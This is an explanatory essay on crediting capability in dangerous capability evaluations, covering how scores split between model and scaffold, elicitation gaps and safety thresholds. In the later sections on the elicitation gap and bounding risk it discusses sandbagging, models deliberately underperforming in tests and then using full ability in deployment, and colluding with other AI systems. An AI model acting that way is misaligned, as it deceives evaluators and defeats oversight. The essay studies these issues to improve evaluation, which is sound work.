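# Model or Scaffold: Crediting Capability in Dangerous Capability Evaluations

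## What is tested in a dangerous capability evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own systems, government institutes run them too, and the results inform decisions about safeguards, access and regulation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet this definition. For example, even if an AI system explained uranium enrichment perfectly, the user would still need to obtain centrifuges.

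A dangerous capability evaluation usually tests a trained network together with software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. The evaluator often allows several tries at each task and sometimes trains the network further. The score is for this whole setup, but people usually quote it under the network's name alone. This matters because other people will later use the same network in other setups, some weaker and some stronger than the one tested.

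### The model

The model is the trained network, without any software added around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network as layers of connected processing units, where each connection has a strength, or weight. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Once training stops, the weights are fixed numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

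A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A language model produces all its output this way, including a command to attack a server.

Developers first train a model to predict text, which is the largest training run. Post-training then uses worked examples and rewards for solved problems to teach the model to follow instructions and write commands that other programs can execute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Post-training can therefore give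 the weights a skill that outside software once had to supply. In an evaluation, "the model" means the weights as they stand when the evaluator starts work.

### One task, step by step

A model can only produce text, so it needs other software to carry out actions such as opening a file. The scaffold is the software around a model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Many writers call it a harness. An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly on an environment, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses "agent" in the same way.

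The standard small exercise in cybersecurity testing is the capture-the-flag task. The solver must find a short hidden string, the flag, which can be reached only by exploiting a weakness or undoing whatever disguises it. Producing the flag proves success, so a program can mark the answer. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a public test set, has 78 such challenges in areas like cryptography, forensics and web exploitation. In one of them, the solver gets a file named "unpackme.flag.py" and is told that it contains a flag.

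The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes software for running such tests, and AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents the simple agent loop that it recommends as a baseline for judging more elaborate ones. Suppose the file turns out to be a small program that decrypts a hidden passage and then executes it. A successful run could go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model an opening text with the task, the format of the flag and a list of tools, say a command line and a text editor.
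2. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and proposes a command that would print the file.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a container, an isolated computing environment, and adds the output to the record of the run.
4. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, which proposes a change to the program's last line so that it prints the decrypted passage instead of executing it.
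5. The scaffold makes the change and runs the program. The output contains the flag, and the model calls a special "submit" tool with the flag as its answer.
6. The scaffold compares the answer with the stored flag, finds a match and ends the run as a success.

A run in which the model gets stuck needs another way to end, so AISI's *Agent Basics* advises always setting a limit on messages, tokens or time. The most important limit for what follows is the token budget, the total amount of text a model may read and write on one task before the scaffold stops it. The scaffold resends the record at every step, so budgets run out quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 50,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has read more than 1.2 million tokens, counting every re-reading. Evaluators set these budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable, and AISI points out that doing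 so assumes a larger budget would not change the result much.

Even this plain loop involves many choices that can turn a failure into a success without any change to the model's weights. The scaffold in AISI's documentation allows one submission by default, but the evaluator can permit more, in which case the model is notified of a wrong flag and can try again. If the model stops calling tools, the scaffold sends a message urging it to continue. If the record grows longer than the model can read at once, the run ends unless the evaluator has switched on a routine that shortens or summarises the older parts. The evaluator can also set the scaffold to retry when the model refuses a request.

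*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the division between model and scaffold in symbols. Let s be the state of the run, meaning everything recorded so far. The scaffold computes c(s), the part of the record it will show the model. The model draws an action a from a probability distribution π(a | c(s)), the environment returns an observation o, and the scaffold builds the next state from s, a and o. Only π is the model. The function c, the state update and the stopping rule all belong to the scaffold. A score B(M, H) therefore depends on both the model M and the harness H, though published tables tend to name only the model.

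### Cyber ranges and time horizons

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine many of the skills that capture-the-flag tasks test one at a time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, which experts have arranged into an attack chain that begins once the intruder has a foothold. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The score is the number of steps an agent completes. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one is easier than breaking into a well-guarded company.

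Ranges also show why it is hard to credit results to the model or the scaffold. If an agent stalls at step 11, for example, the record of its progress does not show why. AISI suggests that the agent may lack the cyber skill for that step or may struggle to sustain a long plan. The second problem depends heavily on how the scaffold manages memory, so a better scaffold might fix it.

A time horizon condenses results on many tasks into one length of time. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. (It is not the time the agent itself takes.) Kwa and colleagues time skilled people on a set of tasks, run agents on the same tasks, and fit the curve

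probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the fit produces h and β for each agent separately. At t = h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon. With natural logarithms and β = 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

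The h in this formula is labelled by agent, but Kwa and colleagues plot it against the model's release date, which is misleading unless the scaffolds are about equally strong. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, addresses this problem by giving every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI accepts that this understates what the models can do, and explains that a horizon holds for that token budget, at 80% success, on tasks similar to those in its suite.

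### What a capability threshold triggers

Several AI companies have written safety policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in advance, that oblige or at least prompt the company to act once its system reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

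OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical for cybersecurity. One is that the model can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. The other is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. OpenAI released the model later that month, according to its *Safety overview*.

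In both announcements, OpenAI explains the threshold in plainer words and adds the condition "with the right tools and access". The formal wording has "the model" as its subject, but nobody could check whether a model meets it without a scaffold, and OpenAI does not say which tools are the right ones.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses the term "AI systems" instead. One of its thresholds covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For each threshold, the policy lists the measures Anthropic itself plans to take, such as filters on use and protection against theft of the weights, separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Earlier versions made stricter commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance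 research centre GovAI, the company at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

### Four decisions that need credit assigned

A company that releases a model through its own servers can monitor use, block accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But customers can write their own scaffolds, so the company needs to know what the model would do with those scaffolds. Testing the model with a weak scaffold may understate its capability, and this shortfall is called the elicitation gap.

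Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Where the model has dangerous capabilities, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", since users can remove safeguards and run copies that no one can monitor. The relevant system is therefore the most capable one anyone will build with those weights while they remain worth using, including by training them further, and no evaluator can test that system directly.

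**Comparing two models.** A government might want to know which of two models is more dangerous, or a buyer which is more capable. If the scaffolds differed, a difference in score may have little to do with the models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises testing the same models across several scaffolds when evaluators want to measure the model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is measured when they want to measure the deployed system. It also asks them to report how far their conclusions change from one scaffold to another. Treating both models identically can also mislead, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a good one, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and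 the European Union. On this view, how strictly to standardise depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

**Forecasting the next model.** Anyone who extends a trend line into next year assumes that its points measure the same thing. If each new model came with a newer scaffold and a larger token budget, the line mixes progress in training with progress in software and spending, which may not continue at the same pace. Strong scaffolds can also help with forecasting. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests that what a model achieves today with a lot of help may be an inexpensive indication of where capabilities are heading.

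Zhang and colleagues argue that people read the same agent score as a fact about the model, a sign of progress in the field and a guide to deployment, and that only the deployment reading is well defined. That seems right for a company that deploys exactly the agent it tested, but less clearly right when a model is released, because people who might misuse it will use scaffolds the evaluator has never seen.

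In an invented example, two models each solve 60 of 100 capture-the-flag tasks. Model A used the simple loop described above and made one submission per task. Model B had twenty tries at each task and needed a scaffold that a team of specialists spent two months writing, which included their notes on how to attack this kind of target. For a decision about whether to sell each agent with its scaffold, the two results look alike, at least on these tasks. They differ for a decision about whether to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads A can get the same score immediately with free software, and probably a higher one with some effort. Someone who downloads B gets a lower score at first, so the decision depends on how soon outsiders could reproduce the specialists' work. A is very likely the stronger model despite the tie, but a forecaster who put both scores on one trend line would see no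 progress between them, whichever model came first.

B received two kinds of help, and evaluators also use two others. Tools and loops let a model run commands, receive the results and keep track of a long task. With repeated attempts, the evaluator either counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds (pass@k) or uses a selector to choose among them. A trained readout is a small component, such as a linear classifier, trained on the model's internal activations to extract an answer that does not appear in the model's output. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, so strictly speaking the evaluator is testing a different model from the original.

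## What it means for a capability to belong to a model

Whether model B in the invented example "can" solve its 60 capture-the-flag tasks depends on what "can" means. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score never measures capability directly, because anyone who treats it as evidence has already assumed some theory of what being capable involves. Evaluators often leave that theory unstated, and at least three such theories are in use.

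### Three readings of "can"

On the *as-supplied* reading, a model can do X if it does X in the form people receive. That form has to include some ordinary software, since a model alone only computes probabilities for tokens. This reading suits a company that will run exactly the agent it tested and doesn't let customers change it. It also describes what an unskilled user can get from the model on the first day. On this reading, B solves fewer than 60 tasks unless the specialists' scaffold ships with it.

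On the *bounded-help* reading, a model can do X if it would do X with help that stays within a stated limit on money, time and expertise. The limit is essential because unlimited help could include the answer. A company that offers a model through its own servers needs this reading if customers write their own scaffolds. A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs it, but with a much looser limit. B passes with a limit of two months of specialist work, but not with a limit of one weekend.

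On the *difference-making* reading, a model gets credit for X if replacing it with another model, with everything else fixed, turns success into failure. People comparing two models want to know this, as do forecasters. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) applies this reading by varying model and scaffold independently on the same tasks. The answer always depends on the replacement. Model B might get credit for X when the replacement is a model from 2023, but not when it is model A.

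*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) draws similar distinctions. A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do now with the resources it has. Its reachable capabilities add what it could do with resources it can obtain for itself, and its absolute capabilities are what it could do given any resources at all. The bounded-help reading falls somewhere between the last two, because it also counts help that people bring to the system.

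### Success when the model "tries"

The most careful account of what these claims mean is *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024). They identify a language model with its weights and architecture, or in other words the function these compute. They treat everything else, including the prompt, the method of picking tokens and the scaffold, as background conditions.

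Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. In bad light he might fail even though he has the skill. He might also succeed without it, if he has memorised which vases are which or if the forgeries happen to be the most battered ones. An account of capability has to handle both kinds of case. It also has to require reliability. A program that prints random tokens could print the right flag, and with a perfect verifier and enough tries it eventually would, but Harding and Sharadin deny that it has the ability. How much reliability to demand depends on the capability, and for some harmful acts a single success may be worrying.

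They think most engineers work with a simple definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. This lets in too much. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Model M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions B in which the following holds reliably across questions about X:

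if M's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then M succeeds at X.

They call the "if" part "trying", without implying that the model has a will. Their behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. If 24 replaces 23, a model that is adding will answer 58, but the model told to output 57 will not. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57, but its answer would probably change if the user wrote "plus" instead of "+".

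An evaluator then runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and calculates the success rate among the rest. The model has the ability if that rate is high enough under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 24 of the other 30. Its raw score is 24%, but its success rate when it tries is 80%. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on this second figure when few attempts remain. The 30 tasks the model tried might also be easier than the 70 it refused.

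On this account, showing a model worked examples in the prompt and asking it to reason step by step both reveal an ability that the weights already have. The examples make the model more likely to try the intended task, and the reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. In a comparison, each model should get the conditions that suit it best.

Harding and Sharadin also count a fine-tuned model as a new one, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and the original training. They add that if very little tuning is enough to produce an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it, though it can be hard to tell eliciting a skill from teaching one. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, and has little effect on its chance of success when it does try. Even a perfect content filter removes an ability only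 from the deployed system, not from the model.

Tools and scaffolds count as background conditions as long as evaluators vary them. Harding and Sharadin would treat any feature that stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model. They also think that software that chains many model calls together in complex ways creates a new model.

### Objections to the conditional account

An old counterexample, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), concerns a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so it seems wrong to say he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin consider the equivalent for AI, a model whose safety training works so well that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. The model might succeed if it tried, but we are inclined to say that training has removed the ability.

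Harding and Sharadin reply with a revised analysis from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, which says that someone can do X if some action is practically available to them such that, if they tried it, they would do X. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that this revision still faces the original objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Mandelkern's group never explains what makes an action practically available. Harding and Sharadin do explain this for language models, saying that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This makes ability a matter of degree, which evaluators can probably accept. A small amount of fine-tuning tends to remove refusals of harmful requests, so a model that never tries is reassuring while its developer controls the weights, but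 much less so once anyone can download them.

Harding and Sharadin accept that the test for trying can be hard to apply, because behaviour can fit more than one explanation and because for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input matters. The test also works badly for agents, because an agent that takes 200 steps through a simulated network will hardly ever produce the same run twice, even when nothing relevant has changed. An evaluator would have to compare goals or results instead of outputs. Harding and Sharadin leave finding the right test for systems built from language models to future work.

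For dangerous capability evaluations, though, the bigger problem is that "some set of background conditions" puts no limit on how much help those conditions can provide. The condition about trying rules out a prompt that gives the model an answer to copy, but not a scaffold that does nine tenths of the work and leaves the model to attempt the rest. Harding and Sharadin could reply that such a scaffold creates a new model, but they call the choice of boundary largely conventional, and their rule ties it to what evaluators happen to hold fixed. If every laboratory adopted the same scaffold, it would become part of every model without any change to the weights. The account is good at separating skill from luck and copying, but a limit on help has to come from somewhere else.

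### METR's three kinds of failure

METR (2024), formerly ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed a way to set that limit in an example set of elicitation guidelines. The aim is a score that reflects what a model could do with plausible further improvements, without making the evaluator carry them all out. The evaluator improves the agent on a set of practice tasks, runs it on separate test tasks, and then reads through the failures and sorts them into three kinds:

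- **Spurious failures** have nothing to do with the underlying ability, and an easy fix would work on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug in the scaffold might cut off part of the instructions. The evaluator can fix the bug and rerun the task, patch the run and continue, or simply count it as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries in good faith to cure them on the practice tasks, but lets any that appear on the test tasks stand.
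- **Trade-off failures** are easy to fix on one task, but the fix might do damage on others. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, while an agent in a hurry would make mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can correct these at test time, or work on them during practice and accept those that remain.

Whether a fix reveals the model's ability therefore depends on how little effort it takes and how generally it applies. The prompt may include facts that help on every task, such as the date or how the tools work. If a model fails because it lacked a hint about one particular task, METR classes that as a real failure. METR also suggests that an attentive person without expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct spurious misbehaviour, which keeps specialists from adding their own knowledge to the fix.

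METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested experimentally whether the three kinds of failure are natural groupings. The boundaries between them also shift as software improves. METR's 2024 examples of real failures include difficulty compressing the record of a long task into what a model can read at once, and AISI's evaluation software now has a setting for that. METR also says that some real failures come from scaffolds that would take a lot of labour to improve, so a failure can be labelled real even if the model could succeed with a better scaffold.

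### Five hard cases

Sharkey and colleagues imagine that GPT-4, a leading model when they wrote, cannot add two six-digit numbers but can use an online calculator. Without web access, it fails as supplied but passes with bounded help, because a calculator is free and useful for any task involving arithmetic. On the difference-making reading, the calculator and the model both get credit, since removing the calculator or substituting a model too weak to use one would cause failure, but the reading gives no way to divide that credit. If every current model can use a calculator, swapping one for another changes nothing and none earns credit over the rest, though how credit is assigned makes no difference to an attacker who only needs the sum.

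In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that nearly contained the solution already. They planted nine security flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The scaffold ran seven agents for three rounds and supplied pattern-matching rules, a hand-written collection of inputs likely to crash the program, and a tool that detects memory errors. This pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes; they reported no token budget for this result. When they switched off the hand-made parts, the model produced no input that triggered a flaw and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

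Riegler and colleagues had revised the scaffold over five versions against these same nine flaws, so much of the solution was in the software before the run began. The pipeline as supplied can find the flaws, but the model alone cannot. Under METR's rule, the help is too specific to count as revealing the model's ability. The model gets almost no credit on the difference-making reading either, because another part of the search also found the one flaw attributed to the model's own reading of the code. Riegler and colleagues caution that the result covers one small model on one target, and they did not test whether a larger model could find the flaws without the scaffold.

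Sharkey and colleagues also give the example of a model with no hacking skill that might carry out an attack once its prompt contains the documentation for an attack tool. The model fails as supplied, and whether it passes with bounded help depends on the manual. The evaluator should allow a public manual that covers a whole class of targets, because attackers will have it too, but not step-by-step instructions for the test machine, which are a hint about one task. If an untrained person could do equally well with the same pages, the model makes no difference to whether one attack succeeds, but it may greatly increase the number of attacks because it can follow the manual on a thousand machines at once and a person cannot. The model should be credited with following instructions accurately and cheaply, which is different from devising an attack and could be dangerous in its own right.

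**A plan written by a stronger model.** Suppose a weak model completes a cyber range only when a stronger one has written out the steps. This is plausible, since powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The weak model fails alone. With bounded help, it passes if its users could get such a plan. They might, since the stronger model could refuse to attack anything but still answer harmless-looking questions about network administration. A saved plan can also circulate long after the stronger model has become unavailable. On the difference-making reading, replacing each model in turn shows what the planning and the execution contributed.

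A model may have the ability to complete a task even if only many copies of it working together can do so. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with a function, and every copy computes the same function, so on their account the number of copies seems to be another background condition. If the software that coordinates the copies is simple and general, the help consists mostly of computing power, which anyone who downloads the weights can buy. Running the same setup with a weaker model would show whether the weights matter.

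*Relic* (2026) distinguishes what a temporary team of agents can do from what an organisation retains in shared structure after the team has gone. If copies of a model succeed only because of notes and routines built up over months of earlier work, someone who downloads the weights would have to rebuild those notes and routines.

### The view that only whole systems have capabilities

Some writers would say these cases are hard only because the question is a bad one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) takes the proper unit to be S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper on classifying capabilities, goes further and treats talk of an algorithm's capabilities as shorthand for what hardware and software do together when the algorithm runs. Riegler and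 colleagues conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the evaluation protocol together.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, makes a related argument about safety. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harmful part is usually the linked web page or the attachment. The model that wrote the email never receives either, so it cannot tell phishing from marketing. The essay concludes that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model.

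This view is right about scores: anyone who credited the small model with nine out of nine flaws would be badly wrong about it.

It is much less help to a developer who is deciding whether to release weights and controls only M. Strangers will choose H, E and U later, thousands of times. Each resulting system will have its own capabilities, but that is true whether the weights are harmless or dangerous. Harmless and dangerous weights differ in how much a stranger has to add. The builder in Riegler's experiment had to supply nearly everything around the small model, whereas a strong model may need only a simple loop and a command line. The philosophical term "narrow ability" fits this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as an ability that something has because of its internal constitution, so that exact duplicates share it. Two copies of the same weights are exact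 duplicates, so they share their narrow abilities whatever software their owners put around them.

Riegler and colleagues accept much of this. They consider model-level testing necessary before release because it is the only tool the developer has at that point. They want developers to publish the results as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise holds that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level.

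Narayanan and Kapoor propose assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. In 2024 they judged that the open models of the time added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. The method still applies, but it requires using the bounded-help reading twice, first to estimate the least help the new model needs to reach a dangerous level, and then to estimate the same for models that anyone can already download.

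## The elicitation gap and the argument from it

An evaluator who asks what a model could do with bounded help has a practical problem, because the help they tried is rarely the best available. Zhang and colleagues' notation, B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H, makes it possible to define the resulting elicitation gap exactly. If H also covers extra attempts and further training, then

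gap = (highest B(M, H) for any H in R) − B(M, H₀)

where H₀ is the setup the evaluator used and R is the set of setups that count as reachable. The gap has no definite size until someone specifies R. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks in a plain loop, 35 after a week's work on the scaffold, and 50 after a specialist team has worked on it for six months. The gap is 15 tasks if R stops at one week and 30 if it stops at six months. If R includes everything anyone will ever invent, nobody can calculate it.

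### Four steps from a failed test

The usual argument for crediting a model with more than the evaluator saw goes like this:

1. A failed test shows only that one setup failed.
2. Other people will try better setups.
3. Those setups will be within their reach.
4. The evaluator should therefore credit the model with what those people could reach.

METR gives another reason to put effort into elicitation. A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is more difficult when the evaluator works hard to get a good score.

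In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a success proves a system can do at least that much, but a failure sets no upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the system's best performance. Their example concerns buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original version of the CyberSecEval 2 test. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart give no token budgets for these scores.

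Failures are still evidence of inability. If a model gets stuck at the same step in ten very different scaffolds, each with far more tokens than a solution needs, it probably can't do that step. Evaluators can also check whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 AISI paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, warns that a score can level off because of a time limit or poor memory management. The argument's first step is sound for a single setup but gets weaker as the evaluator tries more varied ones.

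**Others will do better.** The paper *The Elicitation Game* reports that people have brought out hidden abilities in many models, sometimes long after release. Eliciting abilities may also be getting easier, because strong models can now write scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the overall score of GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.488 to 0.855 with a scaffold built by GPT-5.5, but only to 0.563 with one built by Grok-0.1. Gemini-3.5-flash started at 0.761 and gained less, reaching 0.923 at best. Some of this improvement may come from the builder's knowledge, which is now stored in the scaffold. That matters for crediting the weaker model, but not for an attacker who obtains the finished scaffold.

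One objection is that developers replace their models within months, so attackers will usually switch to a newer model instead of struggling with an old one. That is probably true of models that companies run on their own servers. But the newest models often come with monitoring and refusals, while anyone who has downloaded an older model's weights can keep working on them for years and use free scaffolds as they improve.

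Another objection is that developers now train their models to act as agents, which may leave less capability for outsiders to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart think this may happen but call the prediction very uncertain. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate their capabilities more than it did those of older models.

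**The better setups are within reach.** Whether they are depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are secret. A government might find it easier to attack directly than to spend heavily on getting a model to do it, unless the model offers something new or makes attacks much cheaper. AISI therefore considers different attackers' skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power.

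Some company policies contain a similar rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The review scores this part of the policy at 75%, partly because the policy does not specify its assumptions about those actors' resources.

**The model should get the credit.** This last step uses the bounded-help reading of "can", so it suits decisions about release and access better than comparisons between models.

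### Could any result show that a model is safe?

If evaluators can blame a model's every failure on weak elicitation, no number of failures can support a claim that the model is safe. They couldn't even clear GPT-2, a 2019 model, because someone might still write a much better scaffold for it. The argument can't help them decide which models need safeguards, because it applies equally to all of them.

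The obvious reply is to put a limit on R. The claim "No team of five with $100,000 and published tools will get this model through the cyber range within a year" could turn out to be false. METR asks evaluators to make a similar claim, declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. Ideally, another team would then try to beat the score, and someone would later compare the projected performance with what agents achieved.

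Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) accepts much of the charge and turns it into a proposal for regulation. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development should stop. For tests of existing models, the paper identifies three main assumptions, which are easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm by an AI system acting on its own:

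| Assumption | Misuse by people | An AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, if they can find every route an attacker would find | Much harder, because the system may notice routes that people miss |
| A system that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable, with enough expertise in the subject | No clear way to justify it |
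| Evaluators have elicited enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable, if they have access that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning | No clear way to justify it |

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for example that milder abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, and early enough for evaluators to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify this assumption with any rigour.

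Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can justify the third assumption for autonomous systems, evaluations alone can never clear such a system. Evaluations also can't determine whether that is acceptable, because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to take.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

The right-hand column of the table is so discouraging because it concerns a different kind of elicitation. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains the difference. It treats a capability evaluation as an attempt to set an upper limit on the danger a model poses in a particular deployment. The evaluator replaces an untrusted person or model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, then tests the stand-in.

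*Human-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what human adversaries could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. A red team plays the part of the adversaries, and the evaluator judges whether it is good enough by comparing its labour and skill with theirs. In Redwood's example, the red team is 100 full-time contractors and the adversaries are lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

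*Generalisation-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do on inputs that the evaluators never tried. For instance, a model might deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging) and then use its full ability in deployment. The stand-in is now a version of the model that represents the worst the original might plausibly do. The evaluator has to show that the elicitation would have removed any underperformance, and can't do that by counting contractors.

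That can fail in fairly ordinary ways. Suppose the evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model to do its best on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training may not correct the underperformance. Training on human demonstrations can also teach a model methods that suit it badly. Redwood notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

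The first three steps of the argument are about human-bounding elicitation. They don't cover a model that surprises its evaluators without anyone's help. Barnett and Thiergart think that in this case evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do.

Redwood also partly answers the charge that safety claims are untestable. No red team can represent everyone who will ever work on machine learning, but a developer can divide a deployment into periods during which the available methods stay roughly the same, and repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. The red team can read the same new research as the terrorists, so it should stay ahead of them. This works only while the weights are secure, because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has already published if a later test shows that the model is dangerous.

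### Measuring the gap in training compute

It is hard to say how large the gap usually is, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean something quite different from ten extra points on a test of factual knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses the benefit of a post-training enhancement as the extra training compute, or computing work done in training, that would have had the same effect. The calculation has four steps:

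1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score p.
2. Measure the higher score p* that a model trained with the same C reaches with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their clearest example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. If a model trained with 20C could not match Toolformer without using tools itself, C′ must be larger than 20C, so the gain is more than 20. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

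In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. AISI's elicitation protocol summarizes this as "between five and twenty times", which sounds more precise than it is, because many of the original figures are lower bounds and they vary enormously. Training models to follow instructions was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute on tests of instruction-following, but gave no gain on many other language tests. An agent scaffold called LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost.

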